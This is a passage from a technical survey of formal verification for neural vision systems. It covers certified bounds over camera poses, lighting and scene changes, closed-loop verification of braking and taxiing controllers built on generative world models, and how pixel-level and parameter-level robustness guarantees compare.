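| Pine trees, 10 m | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 24 / 28 min |
| Airport, roll of 1.5° | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 27 / 35 min |
| Garden, 0.5 m | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 20 / 11 min |

The abstract's claim of an error of up to 3% compared with sampling may fit the best cases, such as the chair with a radiance field, but it doesn't fit the results table as a whole. For the pine trees and a movement of 2 metres, the splat bounds were 4.5 times as wide as the sampled range. Sampling misses some extreme colours, so the true ratio is somewhat lower.

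Splitting the range into more pieces reduces the gap but takes longer to run. In the first version, going from 100 to 200 pieces for the 10-metre movement reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the running time from 48 to 82 minutes.

The first version also compared the method with Habeeb and colleagues' earlier one (2024), which works on scenes made of triangles when the camera moves without rotating. The splat method was about twice as fast on one scene and 14 times as fast on another, but its average gap was often wider. For one view of the pine trees with a 2 cm camera movement, the average gap was 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the triangle method.

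### Certifying a classifier around a full circle

Ji and colleagues then moved a camera in a full circle around an object and gave the images to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They divided the circle into small pieces and tried to verify each one. The table compares the share of pieces they certified with the share in which the ResNet classified every sampled image correctly.

| Object and scene type | Pieces | Correct in samples | Certified | Time |
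|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car, splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck, splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Aeroplane, radiance field | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car, radiance field | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 hours |

These are deterministic certificates for a standard type of classifier viewing a reconstructed 3D object, which none of the formula-based methods could provide. They don't cover the whole circle, so an attacker who can put the camera anywhere could choose one of the 4% of positions around the aeroplane where sampling had already found errors. The certificates are more useful to someone who controls the camera and can keep it within the certified arcs, which were mostly side views for the aeroplane and the car.

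Each piece in the splat scenes also covers only about 0.006 degrees, or 4 mm of the path of a camera 40 metres from the aeroplane. The verifier takes about a second per piece. If the camera's height could vary too, and had to be divided as finely, verification would take more than a century.

Two other kinds of network gave mixed results. GateNet estimates an object's position, and Ji and colleagues tried to prove that its error stays within 20% as the camera moves along a line. Depending on the scene, they certified 22% to 70% of the pieces, while sampling found no excessive errors in 38% to 75%. For an object detector based on YOLO2, they certified 42% to 80% of the pieces, while sampling found no failures in 47% to 100%. The detector's certificate guarantees only that it reports some box with confidence above a threshold, not that the box is in the right place. The threshold was about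 0.45 in the splat scenes but only 0.12 in the radiance fields.

### Changing the scene itself

The same bounds work when the camera stays still and the scene changes. Li's group moved two trees by up to a metre, changed their colour and made them more transparent. The later paper also varied the hue and saturation of radiance fields. Both papers bounded the images but didn't certify a network against these changes.

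Moving a lamp is harder to represent because the blobs in these tests have fixed colours that look the same from every direction, and the scene has no lamp position for a verifier to vary. An analyst could let the colours change, but would need another formula to relate them to the lamp's position and to add shadows and glare.

The certificates also assume that the reconstruction is accurate, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. They report its quality as a signal-to-noise ratio, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11% of the full brightness range for the splat version of the airport and about 3% for the pine trees.

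### Scenes with several moving parts

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, studied three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up an arm with two joints (Acrobot). A few flat shapes make up the whole picture in these tasks, so no reconstructed scene is needed. Each part of the picture moves in its own way, whereas DeepG rotates or shifts a whole image.

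The method gives each part a separate picture and a mask marking the pixels that part covers. In Acrobot, the first arm turns by an angle θ₁. The second turns by an angle θ₂ and moves with the end of the first, which is at (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁) if the first arm is r pixels long. DeepG bounds each picture and mask, and CROWN then bounds the blended result. The parts have a fixed front-to-back order, so the verifier doesn't need to compare depths. Bounding images of 100 by 100 pixels took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot.

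The network in these tasks computes how hard to push from an image, so its output affects the next image. Estornell and colleagues bound the push, use that bound to limit the next position and speed, and repeat the process. The bounds were useful for several steps ahead but widened with each step, most visibly for Acrobot's second arm. They also tended to be looser for larger images, which could be due to the images themselves or to the controllers, since each image size had its own.

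The method requires exact models of how the system moves and of how each part appears in the image. A simulator provides both, but Estornell and colleagues say a real system would need further guarantees about the difference between simulation and reality.

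## 2021 to 2026: systems that steer by generated images

In a vehicle, as in the pole and pendulum tasks, the network's output affects the next image, so certifying images one at a time doesn't show whether the vehicle stays safe. A bad estimate may do no harm if the next estimate corrects it, but errors that are tolerable individually can push an aircraft in the same direction until it leaves the runway. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) therefore looked for the states from which a vehicle eventually gets into danger, rather than for every image its network misreads.

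*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) bounds the error in a camera's estimated position and orientation relative to a flat object such as a stop sign. The generator is derived from the camera's focal length and the sign's outline, with no training. Certifying a physical quantity leaves the same gap, because an engineer would still have to work out what happens when a controller acts on slightly wrong estimates many times in a row.

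Verifying a network that steers a vehicle from camera images requires knowing which images the camera could record in each state of the vehicle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a learned surrogate that generates an image for any state. They joined it to the control network, much as Wu and colleagues joined a decoder to a classifier. The joined network maps a few numbers to a steering command, so existing tools for control systems with few inputs can analyse it.

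### One twentieth of a second

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, used a braking problem in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle. The car's state consists of its distance d from the obstacle and its speed v. One step of the loop lasts 0.05 seconds:

1. The generator draws a picture from the state and a latent code z, which stands for whatever else affects the picture, such as the light.
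2. A perception network estimates the distance from the picture.
3. A controller takes this estimate and the true speed, and chooses a braking command u between 0 and 1.
4. The equations of motion give the next state:

d ← d − 0.05v, v ← v − 0.05(2.53 + 5.40u).

Suppose the car is 20 metres away and travelling at 10 m/s, the network estimates the distance as 19 metres, and the controller sets u to 0.6. The car then slows at 5.77 m/s². At the next step it is 19.5 metres away and travelling at 9.71 m/s, and the generator produces a new image.

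The adversary picks the starting state and the latent codes, and the equations of motion determine the rest, so a verifier has to account for every possible choice. If different latent codes can move the braking command anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, the next speed lies between 9.68 and 9.74. The reachable set at step k contains every state the car could be in at that step. If the car always stops before any reachable set includes a distance of zero, it is safe for every starting state considered and every image the generator can produce.

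### A runway in 128 pixels

Katz and colleagues studied a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second, a task much like TaxiNet's. Its state is its distance p from the centreline and its heading error ψ. The images come from a flight simulator, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network estimates p and ψ from each image, and the steering angle is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44ψ,

with distances in metres and angles in degrees. An aircraft that seems to be 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead therefore steers back by 3.7 degrees. Earlier researchers had found sequences of pixel noise that steered the aircraft off the runway, but as Katz and colleagues point out, noise doesn't represent skid marks or changes in lighting.

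Katz and colleagues' generator is a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Two latent inputs represent what the state leaves out, mainly the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a centreline dash is in view. Most verifiers couldn't handle the GAN's architecture, so they trained a simpler network to reproduce its output. They also narrowed the range of each latent input from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced flawed images near the edges. This removed 36% of the latent space available to the adversary, but the generator could still match the training images about as closely as before.

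The researchers divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering angle over all the cell's states and all latent codes, then marked every cell the aircraft could enter next. For aircraft starting anywhere within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre and stayed there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft pointing outwards near the edge, which probably can't turn in time. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work, so the proof doesn't cover a shadow like the one that confused TaxiNet.

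Cai and colleagues found that this method greatly overestimates where the aircraft can go. Within a cell, an aircraft with a larger heading error steers back harder, but the interval calculation combines the largest heading error with the weakest correction. The program then rounds the result up to whole cells, and both overestimates grow with every step. Cai and colleagues carried the link between the state and the steering through the equations of motion. They also unrolled two steps of the loop into one large network, so the program rounds less often. The final reachable set fell from 661 cells to 240. The computation took 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for a version that handled one step at a time.

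A similar generator can also help during training. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) used one to train controllers for simulated landings and for lane following, and also tested the lane-following controllers on a physical vehicle.

### Why a crawling car was hard to verify

For the braking problem, Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. When they verified one step at a time, they couldn't prove any cell safe. They couldn't rule out a collision even for a slow car almost 60 metres from the obstacle.

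The cause was rounding. A car in the slowest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but if any of its possible positions fall in the next cell, the program counts that whole cell as reachable. If the car loses 0.15 metres per second in each step, the fastest car in the cell slows from 0.3 to 0.15, and rounding puts it back at 0.3. In the program's analysis, the car therefore never stops and gets one cell closer at each step. Unrolling two steps lets its speed reach zero before the program rounds it.

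With three steps unrolled, Cai and colleagues verified 2,669 cells. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 others, which left 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, unresolved. Running the controller ten times per second instead of twenty reduced the unresolved share to 7.4%, and running it five times per second reduced it to 3.5%. The car moves further between roundings, so each rounding matters less. The slower controllers were much easier to verify but slightly worse, with 1.7% and 4.4% more cells leading to crashes, respectively.

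The images can affect whether the car stops in time from only about three tenths of this state space. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² with the brake released and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking, and stopping from speed v at a deceleration a takes v²/(2a) metres. It would therefore stop in time without braking from about 39% of the state space, and crash even under full braking from about 32%. The 2,669 verified cells are fewer than the number that would be safe without braking, so rounding must account for many of the unresolved cells.

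### The sun as an input

When a proof covers latent codes between −0.8 and 0.8, an engineer can't tell which conditions those codes represent. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) proposed a generator whose latents are physical quantities. A world model is a network that learns to generate what a system would observe, and "stochastic" means that one state can produce different images. In the colour version of the braking problem, the only latent is the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

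The state passes through several layers that draw the scene. The latent enters only near the end, where it rescales and shifts each channel h of the unfinished picture:

h′ = (1 + γ(z))h + β(z).

The functions γ and β are linear in z. The model makes this adjustment twice, once before the last drawing layer and once on the image. The latent therefore changes the appearance of objects whose positions are determined by the state. This should work well for brightening or tinting a scene, but may work poorly for moving a sharp shadow across the road as the sun rises.

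The product γ(z)h is awkward for a verifier because both factors vary. If γ is at least γ₁ and h is at least h₁, then (γ − γ₁)(h − h₁) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

γh ≥ γ₁h + h₁γ − γ₁h₁.

The right-hand side is linear in γ and h, so bound propagation can use it. Three similar inequalities, built from the other limits, complete the enclosure.

Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour model on images from the CARLA driving simulator. They recorded 240 drives, each with the sun at a fixed altitude. The model has 28,591 weights and trains in about 30 seconds. The table compares their generators with the earlier GANs on test images. Pixel error is the root-mean-square difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns and equals 1 for a perfect match.

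| Problem | Generator | Weights | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Katz's GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Katz's simplified network | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | Smallest world model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | Largest world model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | Cai's GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
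| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | Cai's GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The taxiing result is fairly convincing, because Katz's simplified network had seen the test images during training and still did worse. The braking comparison is less fair, because the colour world model received the sun's true altitude for each test image, while the GAN had to use the middle of its latent range. Cai's training images are also unavailable and may have come from different conditions. Even the colour world model has a typical pixel error of about 12% of the brightness range.

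### Settling 10,000 cells

To verify the braking system, Akinwande and colleagues try a series of methods on each cell:

1. Falsification: simulate 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents. If the program confirms any crash, it marks the whole cell as falsified.
2. Forward analysis: bound the picture, the estimate, the braking and the next state, step by step, until the car must have stopped or might have crashed.
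3. Refinement: adjust the slopes of the bounding lines, and split the cell into smaller ones, usually up to 36.
4. Symbolic analysis: unroll several steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. Backward analysis: start from the crash and work out which earlier states could lead to it. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step contain none of these states, the cell is safe.

The forward analysis carries its bounds from one step to the next without rounding them to a shared grid, so it avoids the problem of the car that never stops.

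| Outcome | Grey images, Cai's GAN | Colour images, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified by refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

On the grey images, the procedure settled every cell, verifying 6,536 and falsifying 3,464. It repeated Cai's 2,669 proofs in under 10 GPU-hours and spent nearly all the remaining time on cells that Cai's method had left open. This is a large advance in verification, but the proofs cover little more than one image for each distance, because each of the generator's four latent numbers may vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. During training these numbers came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so only about four random draws in a billion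 would have all four numbers in that range. The generator is Cai's GAN, not the world model with the sun, and it reproduces the scene poorly.

The colour result allows real variation, since it covers the full range of sun altitudes. It is incomplete. The program has verified 4,677 cells and left 1,825 unresolved, including 1,822 it had not yet analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. Cai's colour GAN could not serve as a comparison because its verification problem didn't fit in the memory of an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor.

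They also replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention (the mechanism behind transformers), with a simpler convolutional one. In a separate test with 10 GPU-hours per network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network as large as the original. The largest network was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the other two. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate perception network.

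The paper also states that all the images are simulated and that no theorem connects the world model to a real camera. The researchers don't know why symbolic analysis settled only three cells. They don't claim that their bounds account for rounding in the software library that computes them, so the certificates are deterministic only if that rounding doesn't invalidate the bounds.

### A sun that can jump between frames

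In the colour proof, the adversary chooses a new solar altitude at every step, up to 238 times in one run. The sun can therefore be on the horizon in one frame and overhead in the next, a twentieth of a second later. Cai and colleagues also let the latent codes change at each step.

This adversary can choose the same sun altitude every time, so a proof against it also covers every drive under a fixed sun. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a car has one metre to spare. Under a high sun, the network brakes late while the obstacle is far away, which uses up 0.8 metres. Under a low sun, it brakes late when the obstacle is near, which also uses up 0.8 metres. The car stops in time under either fixed sun, but if an adversary switches from high to low halfway through, the car loses 1.6 metres and crashes.

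A failure found by this kind of search may therefore be one that wouldn't occur in a real drive. An engineer can check by repeating the run with the sun held still. Most failures in this benchmark would probably remain, because full braking can't prevent a crash from about 32% of the state space, and that region accounts for roughly 3,200 of the 3,498 falsified cells.

Letting the latents change freely also simplifies verification, because the verifier doesn't have to track their values from one step to the next. To model a fixed sun exactly, it would have to treat the altitude as a third state variable that never changes, which would multiply the number of cells. A compromise that needs less computation would be to divide the altitudes into narrow bands and produce a separate proof for each. The altitude could then change only within its band, and the proofs together would still cover every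 fixed altitude.

How unrealistic the jumps are depends on the latent. The sun doesn't move noticeably during a 12-second stop, but the light on a road can flicker as a car passes under trees, and an attacker with a lamp can switch it on and off. In the taxiing problem, the view of the centreline dashes changes in a regular pattern as the aircraft rolls forward, but the adversary doesn't have to follow that pattern.

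### One image per state

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, remove the latent variables from the image generator. Their generator produces exactly one image for each state, so the adversary can choose the system's starting state but not how a given state looks. They argue that lathents without physical meaning make the set of generated images larger than the set the camera produces, and that this overestimate grows with each step of the analysis.

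Their tests support this for four simple scenes: a pole on a cart, a pendulum, a car climbing a hill and a braking car. In a drawing of a cart and pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the whole picture, so any variation a GAN adds is spurious. With the same verifier and starting states, the deterministic model's reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than the GAN's. Its images were also closer to the real ones in all four tasks.

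Geng and colleagues train their generator on two goals at once. It should match the camera's image I, and the controller C should respond to the generated image Î as it does to the real one:

loss = pixel error + λ(C(Î) − C(I))².

For the hill-climbing car, the second term reduced the average difference between simulated and real paths from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. The "real" system here is the original simulator. At λ = 100, the paths still matched, but the pixel error was about six times as high as without the second term. Geng and colleagues note that with a large λ, the generator fits the controller instead of the camera. If engineers retrained the controller, they might have to retrain the generator too. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this dependence by fitting their model to the images alone.

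Removing the latents makes sense when the state determines the image. On a road, the same state can produce different images as the light changes, but a deterministic model generates only one image for each state. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation that makes the problem hard, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may struggle with large changes in lighting.

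Extra state variables also make certification harder. With four state variables and 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, Geng and colleagues' best method left 8% of the starting states unresolved for the cart and pole, and 56% for the braking car.

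## What a guarantee over parameters leaves out

Every certificate over parameters excludes images that the generator never produces. For example, a proof that covers every altitude of the sun doesn't cover a dead pixel in the camera, because the generator never produces images with dead pixels. Some of the excluded images also fall outside an ordinary pixel guarantee, so it helps to compare the sets of images that the two kinds of certificate cover.

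### Two sets that barely overlap

The greyscale image in the brightening example has 28 by 28 pixels and 256 possible grey levels. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most one level can produce 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. An attacker who can brighten the whole image by up to 51 levels can produce 52. The two sets share only the original image and the one that is a single level brighter, so a certificate against either attacker leaves out nearly all the images the other can produce.

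The table compares a pixel norm-ball of one grey level with a parameter set that describes a camera's pose and a lamp's position.

| Change to the picture | Pixel norm-ball | Camera and lamp parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate noise of one level on each pixel | Covered | Not covered |
| Very faint smear on the lens | Covered | Not covered |
| Camera turned, within the stated range | Not covered | Covered |
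| Lamp moved, within the stated range | Not covered | Covered |
| Camera turned beyond the range | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sticker on the sign | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sensor pixel stuck at white | Not covered | Not covered |
| Strong shadow from an object missing from the scene model | Not covered | Not covered |

The pixel guarantee has one real advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on the cause of a change. A smear, a compression error and an attacker's noise are all covered if they are faint enough. But faint is all they can be, and half of the table lies outside both guarantees. (The stuck pixel depends on the norm. If it should have been 0.6 and reads 1, the Euclidean distance is only 0.4, which a ball of radius 0.5 would include.)

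The limits on a parameter's range are easy to see. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) attacks a system with rotations of up to 10 degrees either way and contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.4, so a camera tilted by 12 degrees is clearly outside those limits. A cause of variation that has no parameter is harder to notice, because a specification lists only the parameters that someone thought to include.

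Stickers are a common example, since an attacker can print a pattern, attach it to a sign and completely change a small part of the picture. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, placed such patches in reconstructed 3D scenes and viewed them from many camera positions. A patch that worked from the view it was made for often failed outside a narrow range of views. That limits the attack, but a certificate over camera positions around the clean sign doesn't cover any view of the patched sign. An analyst could add the patch to the generator, but a colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels takes 7,500 numbers, more than twice as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

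An attacker can also put an object in the scene. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes 3D objects that mislead a robot's vision-based controller. The objects remained effective under brighter and dimmer light, against other backgrounds and with added sensor noise. A proof that covers lighting changes in the scene without the object wouldn't apply to any of these cases.

### Noise at right angles to the generator

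Even when the sets differ this much, robustness to one might still bring robustness to the other. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* with a generator they knew exactly, which shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They call the resulting set of images a manifold, meaning a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images.

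They attacked each image by changing every pixel by up to 0.3, then searched for the closest image that the generator could have drawn of the same letter in the same font. It was almost always the original, so the noise had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle, as checkerboard noise does in the brightening example. They found the same pattern on handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from neighbouring images.

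Stutz's group also found failures on the manifold by searching the generator's inputs for an image that the classifier got wrong even though its true label hadn't changed. These failures were considerably harder to find and looked like ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an 8 with a missing tail.

The most useful result is that, as the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the classifier made fewer errors on the test set and searches over the generator's inputs succeeded less often. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed, except for classifiers trained on attacked images. Resistance to parameter changes thus seems close to ordinary accuracy on new images, which engineers already try to improve, but resistance to pixel attacks needs separate work.

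Stutz and colleagues used small images, and their learned generator often produced unrealistic faces, so their evidence is strongest for the letters. Later work is consistent with their findings, though. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) concludes that training on pixel attacks concentrates on directions that leave the manifold and ignores failures on it. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes that repeated pixel-gradient steps drift off the manifold. Its method is meant to keep the steps closer to the manifold so that the attack works on more networks.

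### When one kind of robustness costs the other

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that the two kinds of robustness can even conflict. Its argument uses an artificial image with one strong clue and many weak ones.

Suppose the correct label y is either +1 or −1. One pixel has an average value of y and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. Each of 10,000 other pixels has an average of only 0.02y and a standard deviation of 1. Each of these alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their sum has an average of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum is also right 97.7% of the time.

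A noise attacker who changes each pixel by 0.04 can move the sum's average from 200y to −200y. A classifier that uses the sum is then right only 2.3% of the time. The same noise barely affects the strong pixel, whose sign is still right 97.3% of the time.

An attacker who can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong pixel to any of 49 positions. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel's usual position then gets a weak pixel instead, and does little better than a coin toss. The shift doesn't change the sum, which doesn't depend on where each pixel is.

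A cleverer classifier can't escape this by much. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for noise of this size and N possible positions, the average of a classifier's error rates under the two attacks is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of positions grows. The crux is whether photographs resemble this model. In the model, the strong pixel looks much like its neighbours once it has moved, so a classifier can't search for it. A stop sign's outline is easy to recognise wherever it appears. The proof therefore shows that a conflict is possible, and experiments have to establish how large it is in practice.

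The table shows their results for MNIST. The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and the other attack rotated the digit by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels. In the last column, the attacker could choose whichever attack worked on a given digit. (Two of the entries follow from averages that the paper reports.)

| Trained against | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under rotation and shift | Accuracy under either |
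|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Rotation and shift | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Both | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

Training a network against noise gave it almost no protection from rotation, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, with noise of up to four grey levels, the network trained against noise was 71.0% accurate under noise but 8.7% accurate when the attacker could choose either noise or rotation. The network trained against rotation was 0.0% accurate under noise. These accuracies were measured under attack, not certified, but no valid certificate could show higher ones. No valid verifier could certify the rotation-trained network for that noise on any test image, because the attack found a failure on every one.

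Training against both attacks worked much better, though it lost some accuracy under each. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker combine the two by dividing the budget between rotation and noise, for example a turn of up to 15 degrees with noise of up to two levels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% when the attacker could choose either attack to 56.0% when it could combine them. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. A slightly rotated, slightly noisy image belongs to neither of the original sets, so certificates for both sets still give no guarantee for the combination.

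Wu and colleagues' result for shear looks inconsistent with this, because training on pixel noise raised the certified share by 11 points. The size of the changes probably explains the difference. Their certificates covered slight variations on a sheared digit, while Tramèr and Boneh's attacker could turn a digit by 30 degrees. Training on noise also makes a network easier to analyse, which helps a verifier even when it doesn't help against an attack.

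*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) proposes another way to reduce the conflict, which is to alternate at random during training between noise, rotation with shifts, and combinations of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that networks designed to respond consistently to rotation are much less vulnerable to geometric attacks, so their training might be able to concentrate on noise. No one seems to have repeated Tramèr and Boneh's test on the much larger networks of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear how much of the conflict remains.

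### How much a generator can draw

A generator with two parameters can change a picture in only two independent ways at any setting. With thousands of parameters, it can change the picture in many more ways, so a guarantee over the parameters excludes less pixel noise.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) builds its attack on the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The encoder compresses a 256-by-256-pixel colour image (196,608 values) into a latent code of 4,096 numbers, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The attack encodes a photograph, adjusts the code for 150 steps to raise a classifier's loss, and decodes the result.

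Encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack fooled the classifiers 10.2% of the time. Adjusting the code before decoding raised the rate to 96.8%, averaged over nine ImageNet classifiers, including the one that guided the attack. Searching over this generator's inputs can therefore be about as effective an attack as searching over pixels.

Geometry explains part of this. For small changes, an attacker can use only the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along directions in which the generator can change the image. If those directions were unrelated to the gradient, k parameters would capture about √(k/d) of the gradient's length in an image with d values. For an image with 196,608 values, that is 0.3% with two parameters. With 4,096 parameters it is 14%, and an attacker can make up for the loss with larger changes.

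The attack made large changes to the images. Its full version penalizes changes above 16 grey levels but doesn't forbid them. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels, so many pixels must have changed by more than 16. Eight people judged only 19% of the attacked pictures to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of the real photographs. A certificate over a large enough ball of latent codes would include these images, which fall outside a norm-ball of one or even eight levels.

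That certificate would still be incomplete, because the decoder tends to produce smooth changes rather than fine-grained noise. Shaar and colleagues acknowledge that it may exclude attacks that need fine detail. The certificate would also be extremely hard to obtain. Verifying over parameters is useful when they have few dimensions, but this set has 4,096, more than the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The learned generators in the 2026 verification competition had four to eight variable parameters. A generator that an existing verifier can handle will therefore usually exclude most pixel noise.

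### Adding a margin around the generated images

Pixel guarantees and parameter guarantees can also work together. Suppose an engineer can establish two conditions for some distance ε:

Coverage means that for every real image r in the intended conditions, there is some θ in Θ such that ‖r − g(θ)‖ ≤ ε and r and g(θ) have the same correct label.

Margin: for every θ in Θ, the network F gives the correct label to every image within ε of g(θ).

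F is then correct on every real image r, because coverage places r within ε of some generated image and the margin condition ensures that F is right everywhere within that distance. The generator accounts for large changes with known causes, leaving the margin to cover the small differences that remain, including sensor noise. If an attacker can also add noise of size ε′ to the real image, the margin has to be ε + ε′.

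A verifier can check the margin by analysing F(g(θ) + δ), where δ contains one small number per pixel. This makes the problem high-dimensional again, but some existing methods already provide a margin. The first rotation proofs with DeepPoly allowed noise of 0.001 per pixel. In TSS, the certified radius R exceeds M, the upper bound on the distance from any rotated image to the nearest one in the grid, so any image within R − M of a rotated image is also safe, without further computation.

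The weak point of a guarantee over parameters is its coverage. Wong and Kolter's result for learned generators has the same form, but it holds with high probability rather than for every image. Measured errors, which the table converts to the usual scale of 255 grey levels, suggest how large ε would have to be.

| Generator | Typical error per pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| Largest world model for the taxiing aircraft | 8 |
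| Splat scene of pine trees | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion's autoencoder | 13 |
| Splat scene of the airport | 28 |
| World model for the braking car, in colour | 30 |

The pixel benchmark for small colour images in the 2025 verification competition allowed each pixel to change by one level. A typical image would need a margin at least 8 to 30 times as wide, measured by the largest change to any pixel, because the largest error is at least as big as the typical one. The argument therefore fails on these figures.

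The same error per pixel gives a smaller Euclidean distance in a smaller image. The runway images have only 128 pixels, so an error of 8 levels per pixel gives a distance of about 0.36, which randomized smoothing can cover for some classifiers. A Stable Diffusion image has 196,608 values, so an error of 13 levels per value gives a distance of about 22. If all 100,000 samples agree, smoothing with the noise level TSS used for rotation could certify a radius of only about 1.9.

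These figures can overstate coverage because they are averages, and coverage has to hold for the worst image. They can also understate it because they mostly compare a real image with the one generated for the same state, and another θ might give a closer match. That match would be good enough for a classifier as long as the label stayed the same. For a network that estimates distance, a close match generated for the wrong distance could be worse than no match.

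Pixel error may also be a poor measure of how much the generator's mistakes affect the network's output. If the generator draws a fence one pixel too far to the left, the pixel error is large, but the output may barely change. An engineer could instead measure the difference in output, which requires no pixel norm. Let M(x) be the correct label's lead over the next label, as in the proof from a grid of tests. If M(r) is never more than τ below M(g(θ)) for a real image r and its matching θ, and a verifier proves that M(g(θ)) is greater than τ over the whole parameter set, then F is correct on the real images. But retraining F changes M, so the engineer would have to measure τ again.

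Yuan and Zhang measured fidelity by behaviour in this way, though without a proof. They compared how often a patch fooled a network in their reconstructions and in matching photographs of seven real scenes. The overall success rates agreed to 99.30%. The simpler method of pasting a rotated and warped patch into a photograph reached 93.54%, but it often predicted success at close range and steep angles, where the printed patch almost never worked. A good average can therefore hide a systematic error in one part of the parameter set. The test also covered only flat patches in mostly still scenes, and left out 3D objects and displays that change over time.

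### Certified, but secure against what?

Even a correct certificate may do little for security. Cullen and colleagues argue in *Position* that certificates risk becoming "security theater", because users may trust the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for every image. Researchers know the correct labels in published tests, but nobody knows them in use, when an image may have been attacked before it reaches the certification program. If someone has already rotated a sign far enough to fool the network, smoothing may certify the wrong label for a further ten degrees in each direction.

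This objection applies to certificates computed for a photograph after it arrives, like those of IndivSPT. It is weaker when the generator renders the scene from its parameters. An engineer who certifies a runway detector over a range of camera poses knows the right answer from θ and finishes the proof before the aircraft takes off. The proof then covers a real image only if that image belongs to the certified set, which is the coverage condition again.

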